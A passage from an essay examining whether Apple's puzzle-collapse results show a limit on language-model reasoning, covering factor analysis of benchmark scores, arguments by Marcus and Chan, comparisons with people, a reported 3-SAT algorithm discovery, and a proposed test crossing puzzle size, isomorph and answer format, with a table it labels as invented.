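where the weights w₁ and w₂ differ from task to task and the error covers quirks such as confusing instructions. The method estimates the weights from the scores.

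Unlike human test-takers, language models vary in size, and larger ones tend to do better at almost everything. A factor that looks like general intelligence may therefore be little more than size. Kearns let each ability depend on the language model's size and assumed that scores follow an S-shaped curve, starting at the level of guessing and flattening out near 100%.

Ordinary factor analysis found one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variation the tasks shared. In Kearns's version, no factor dominated, and the three largest accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns concludes that the apparent general ability was a stand-in for size. But a version with the S-shaped curve and no information about size produced almost the same split, 41%, 37% and 14%. The curve, more than the allowance for size, seems to explain why no factor dominated.

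Kearns also hid one task at a time and predicted its highest scores from the other 18. The average squared error was 1.156, compared with 1.473 for an existing method that doesn't adjust for quirks of individual tasks and 3.561 for predicting from size alone. The advantage over the existing method could easily be chance (p = 0.637), and about 70% of it comes from a single task, in which the solver uses a person's schedule to work out when they were free.

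The factor that accounted for 14% had its largest weights on tasks that involve keeping track of something over several steps, such as the shuffled objects task, in which people swap items in pairs and the solver works out who ends up with what. Logical deduction and spotting fallacies depended more on another factor. Writing out a Hanoi solution mostly requires keeping track of the disks, so it may measure an ability that is partly separate from logical deduction.

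That is only a suggestion, because Kearns interpreted the factors after seeing which tasks grouped together, every task was multiple choice, and none was a Tower of Hanoi. The leaderboard that supplied the scores closed in March 2025, so the sample also predates most reasoning models. Apple's results cover four puzzles and seven models or settings, which is far too few for this kind of analysis.

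### Whether machines should outdo people

A common reply to the Apple study is that people would fail too. In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?* (2025), Marcus accepts that many people make mistakes on the Tower of Hanoi with eight disks, but he thinks this reply excuses the models too easily. People invented computers and calculators to get long calculations right, and he thinks artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with the full range of human mental abilities, should combine human adaptability with a machine's reliability. He argues that people often fail for lack of memory, which should not limit a computer with gigabytes of it. He adds that Herbert Simon had already solved the puzzle with a program in 1957.

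A practical danger, as Marcus points out in *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, is that a model can appear to have mastered the puzzle when it succeeds with six disks, and then fail with eight. Its users would have to test every size and variation separately.

This is a strong argument about trust but a weaker one about reasoning. A program of a few lines can solve the puzzle without error, and nobody credits it with reasoning. People who reason well still make mistakes. Flawless execution is therefore neither enough to show reasoning nor required for it, and a score that measures it mainly measures dependability.

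The argument about memory is partly right, because a model keeps track of the disks through the text in its context window, which is not much like a computer looking up stored values. But when Su and colleagues showed the models the disks after every move, the models still got stuck in loops, so poor memory can't explain those failures.

Simon Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, considers the question of AGI irrelevant. He says reasoning models are already useful, whether or not they can solve the Tower of Hanoi. Marcus replied that their usefulness is no reason to stop disputing claims that AGI is near.

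### Judging the process

In a message that Marcus quotes, Iman Mirzadeh, a joint lead author of the Apple study, argues from the models' written thoughts that "their process is not logical and intelligent". Mirzadeh's main evidence is that the models did no better when the prompt gave them the algorithm. In the same message, Mirzadeh denies arguing that models are unintelligent because they have limits and people don't.

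Cronbach and Meehl recommend this kind of evidence. They point out that if students do badly on a mathematics test because they misread the questions, their low scores can't be taken as a sign of weak mathematics. A close look at the models' work shows several different faults. Some models gave up because the list was long, and some chose a legal move and then miscopied the row of checkers. Others reported rule violations that had not occurred, which is the only one of these faults that is plainly a failure of logic.

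Written thoughts are also an imperfect record of how a model reaches its answer. Marcus cites the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati, who found that these thoughts don't always match what the model does and that people read too much into them. Chan noticed that models solving River Crossing sometimes gave a correct answer after their written reasoning had failed to reach one. If so, written thoughts are weak evidence about a model's intelligence, whether they look sensible or confused. People's reasoning can look bad too. Most of Reber and Kotovsky's students solved the Balls and Boxes puzzle but could then say almost nothing useful about how it worked.

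### From a narrow task to a general claim

Chan objects mainly to drawing conclusions about reasoning in general from four puzzles, and compares this with an episode from the 1960s, when Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed that a neural network with a single layer cannot compute "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Networks with more layers can compute it. Chan thinks critics have often repeated the pattern since, finding a failure in a simple setting and concluding that a system's impressive results elsewhere must be an illusion.

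Chan also rejects the idea that a system either reasons or merely recalls. People catch balls without solving equations, and experts often reuse approaches that worked before. For Chan, the important question is how far such habits carry over to new problems. Before accepting a limit as fundamental, Chan would want a mathematical proof or a strong trend across many tasks. Chan would also want an explanation of why the limit matters for the things models do well, such as writing code, and a reason to expect it to last.

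The history is a reason for caution, but it doesn't refute the Apple result, since the limit on single-layer networks was real. Chan accepts that models may be unable to carry out hundreds of steps by hand, but disagrees with the Apple paper about what follows from that.

Marcus answers that the puzzles are not the only evidence. The other evidence includes the grammar test by Petty and colleagues and LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark on whose hard problems he says models scored zero. Cronbach and Meehl would look for this kind of agreement between different tests. But they would also want to know which results would count against the interpretation, and that can't be learned from a list of failures.

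### People at eight disks

Marcus gives no figures for how often people fail with eight disks. The nearest data come from Fansher and colleagues' five-disk puzzle, which most people finished, even when they had to solve it in their heads. Eight disks require at least 255 moves, which would take about 21 minutes on a screen or an hour mentally at the pace of their online participants. Practice would probably make people faster.

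Those participants also had an easier task than the models Apple tested. They learned at once when a move was illegal and could try another, whereas one illegal move failed a model's whole answer. In a fair comparison, people would write out all 255 moves with no disks and no feedback. Someone who made a mistake once every 200 moves on average would pass about 28% of the time.

Shojaee and colleagues compare their models with one another but not with people. Khouja and colleagues gave people and models the same problems, but these were about languages and did not grow step by step. No study appears to have given people and models the same enlarged puzzle in the same form. It is therefore unknown whether a model that fails with eight disks does worse than a person would.

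### What the scores predicted

If the puzzle size at which a model fails reflects its general reasoning, that size should predict how well the model handles unfamiliar problems of other kinds. Shojaee and colleagues did not test this. Their thinking models beat the ordinary versions on both medium-sized puzzles and the 2025 AIME, but this is only slight evidence that puzzle scores predict performance elsewhere, and it comes from just two pairs of models. Beyond the collapse, every model scores about zero, so scores there cannot predict which model will do better at something else.

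Marcus made bolder predictions in June 2025, asking why anyone would expect a model that can't carry out something as basic as the Tower of Hanoi to get military strategy or molecular biology right. Marcus called models great on familiar problems and "suspect" on anything else, and expected many more papers to support Apple's results. Later studies did find that newer models also fail on enlarged puzzles, but Marcus's broader doubts about what models can do have held up less well.

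"A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT" (Anthropic, October 2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the core of a new 3-SAT algorithm on 16 October 2026 without human input. A 3-SAT problem is a list of conditions such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true". The solver must decide whether some assignment of true and false to the n variables satisfies them all. Trying every assignment can take 2^n attempts.

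Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, every method needs time that grows at least as fast as 2^(cn), for some constant c above zero. In 2^o(n), the exponent grows more slowly than n. If the exponent were the square root of n, for example, 100 variables would give 2^10, or about a thousand, instead of 2^100. The new algorithm therefore refuted the hypothesis.

The model could not have memorised an algorithm that nobody had published, so its discovery is hard to reconcile with a general barrier to reasoning about unfamiliar problems. But Shojaee and colleagues wrote only that current approaches "may be" meeting fundamental barriers, and they tested models from early 2025. A discovery in late 2026 can't show that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had no such limit.

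The discovery also doesn't show how a model that only writes text handles a long puzzle, because finding an algorithm is different from carrying it out. A solver searching for an algorithm can fail many times, since it needs only one success and can repair a faulty proof. In Apple's test, one illegal move makes the whole answer wrong. The model that found the 3-SAT algorithm might still put a disk on the wrong peg at move 90. If it did, its puzzle score would be a very poor guide to its reasoning.

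### Crossing puzzle size with wording and answer format

Shojaee and colleagues changed the size of a puzzle but kept its form, and the psychologists who studied isomorphs did the opposite. A better test would vary both. No published commentary appears to apply the isomorph research directly to the Apple study, so the case for such a test is an inference from experiments on people.

Chan observed informally that models seemed to do much better on the three-pair River Crossing puzzle when the prompt described jealous husbands or missionaries and cannibals instead of actors and agents. The version with husbands is an isomorph of Apple's puzzle, so it takes the same number of moves. Chan gives no scores, but suspects that the models remembered solutions to the familiar versions, which are easy to find online. If so, the training data contained the puzzle many times, but rarely in Apple's wording.

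A full test could use three isomorphs: the Tower of Hanoi, the letter puzzle that starts from AAA, and Monster Change. All three can grow from three disks, letters or monsters to ten. At each size, models would answer in three formats:

- the complete list of moves
- one move at a time, with the current state shown
- the state after a given number of moves of the shortest solution

Asking where the disks are after a given number of moves keeps the answer short. After five moves of the three-disk Tower of Hanoi solution, for example, disk 1 is on the left peg, disk 2 in the middle and disk 3 on the right. Lawsen asked for a program that prints the solution, but this would be less informative because the same code works for any number of disks.

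Combining eight puzzle sizes, three isomorphs and three formats gives 72 conditions. With 25 answers per condition, as in Apple's study, the measured success rate has a standard error of ten percentage points when the true rate is 50%. Using 100 answers per condition would reduce that to five points but would require 7,200 answers per model. Each move should have the same short code in every version, so that the cover story doesn't lengthen the list of moves.

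Before the test, a program should list every state and legal move in each version of a puzzle, check that these match one to one across versions, and find a solution to each. Even a ten-disk Tower of Hanoi has only 59,049 states. This kind of check would have shown that some of Apple's river-crossing puzzles were impossible.

Researchers should give a group of people the same instructions and answer formats, at least for the smaller puzzles. Each person should see only one cover story, because solving one version might help with another. The researchers should record how long people take instead of stopping them early, since people can spend half an hour on Monster Change and still solve it.

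The numbers in this table are invented. They show the percentage of puzzles that one model might solve with two of the cover stories and two of the formats.

| | N = 4 (15 moves) | N = 5 (31 moves) | N = 7 (127 moves) | N = 8 (255 moves) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disks, full list | 100 | 96 | 40 | 0 |
| Letters, full list | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Disks, one move at a time | 100 | 100 | 92 | 84 |
| Letters, one move at a time | 100 | 96 | 88 | 80 |

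When the model lists every move, changing only the cover story lowers the point of collapse from eight disks to five. The model sometimes writes 127 correct moves about disks but never 31 about letters, so the length of the list can't explain the difference. Either the letters are harder to work with or the model knows the disk version from its training. The first explanation would gain support if people also did much worse with letters. If they did equally well with both, familiarity would be the more likely cause, though what is easy for people may still be hard for a model.

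The gap in the table almost closes when the model answers one move at a time. This model can choose correct moves in either version, so its trouble with letters comes from keeping track of them over a long answer. If the last row were all zeros, the model could not choose the moves at all, and its success with disks would look more like recall.

Suppose instead that the model's accuracy collapsed at eight in both versions when it wrote full lists of moves. The cause would probably be something the versions share, such as the number of moves. If the model could still give the state after move 200, it would understand the solution and fail only at writing it out. A collapse at eight in every version and format, on puzzles that people could solve in the same form, would be much better evidence of a limit on reasoning than Apple's results.

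That limit would still apply to only one problem space. To learn whether it reflects reasoning in general, researchers would have to run the test on dozens of models and compare the results with scores on unfamiliar problems in fields such as law and biology. If it does, models that collapsed later should do better on those problems than models of similar size that collapsed earlier, and their advantage should be smaller on questions that require only recall.
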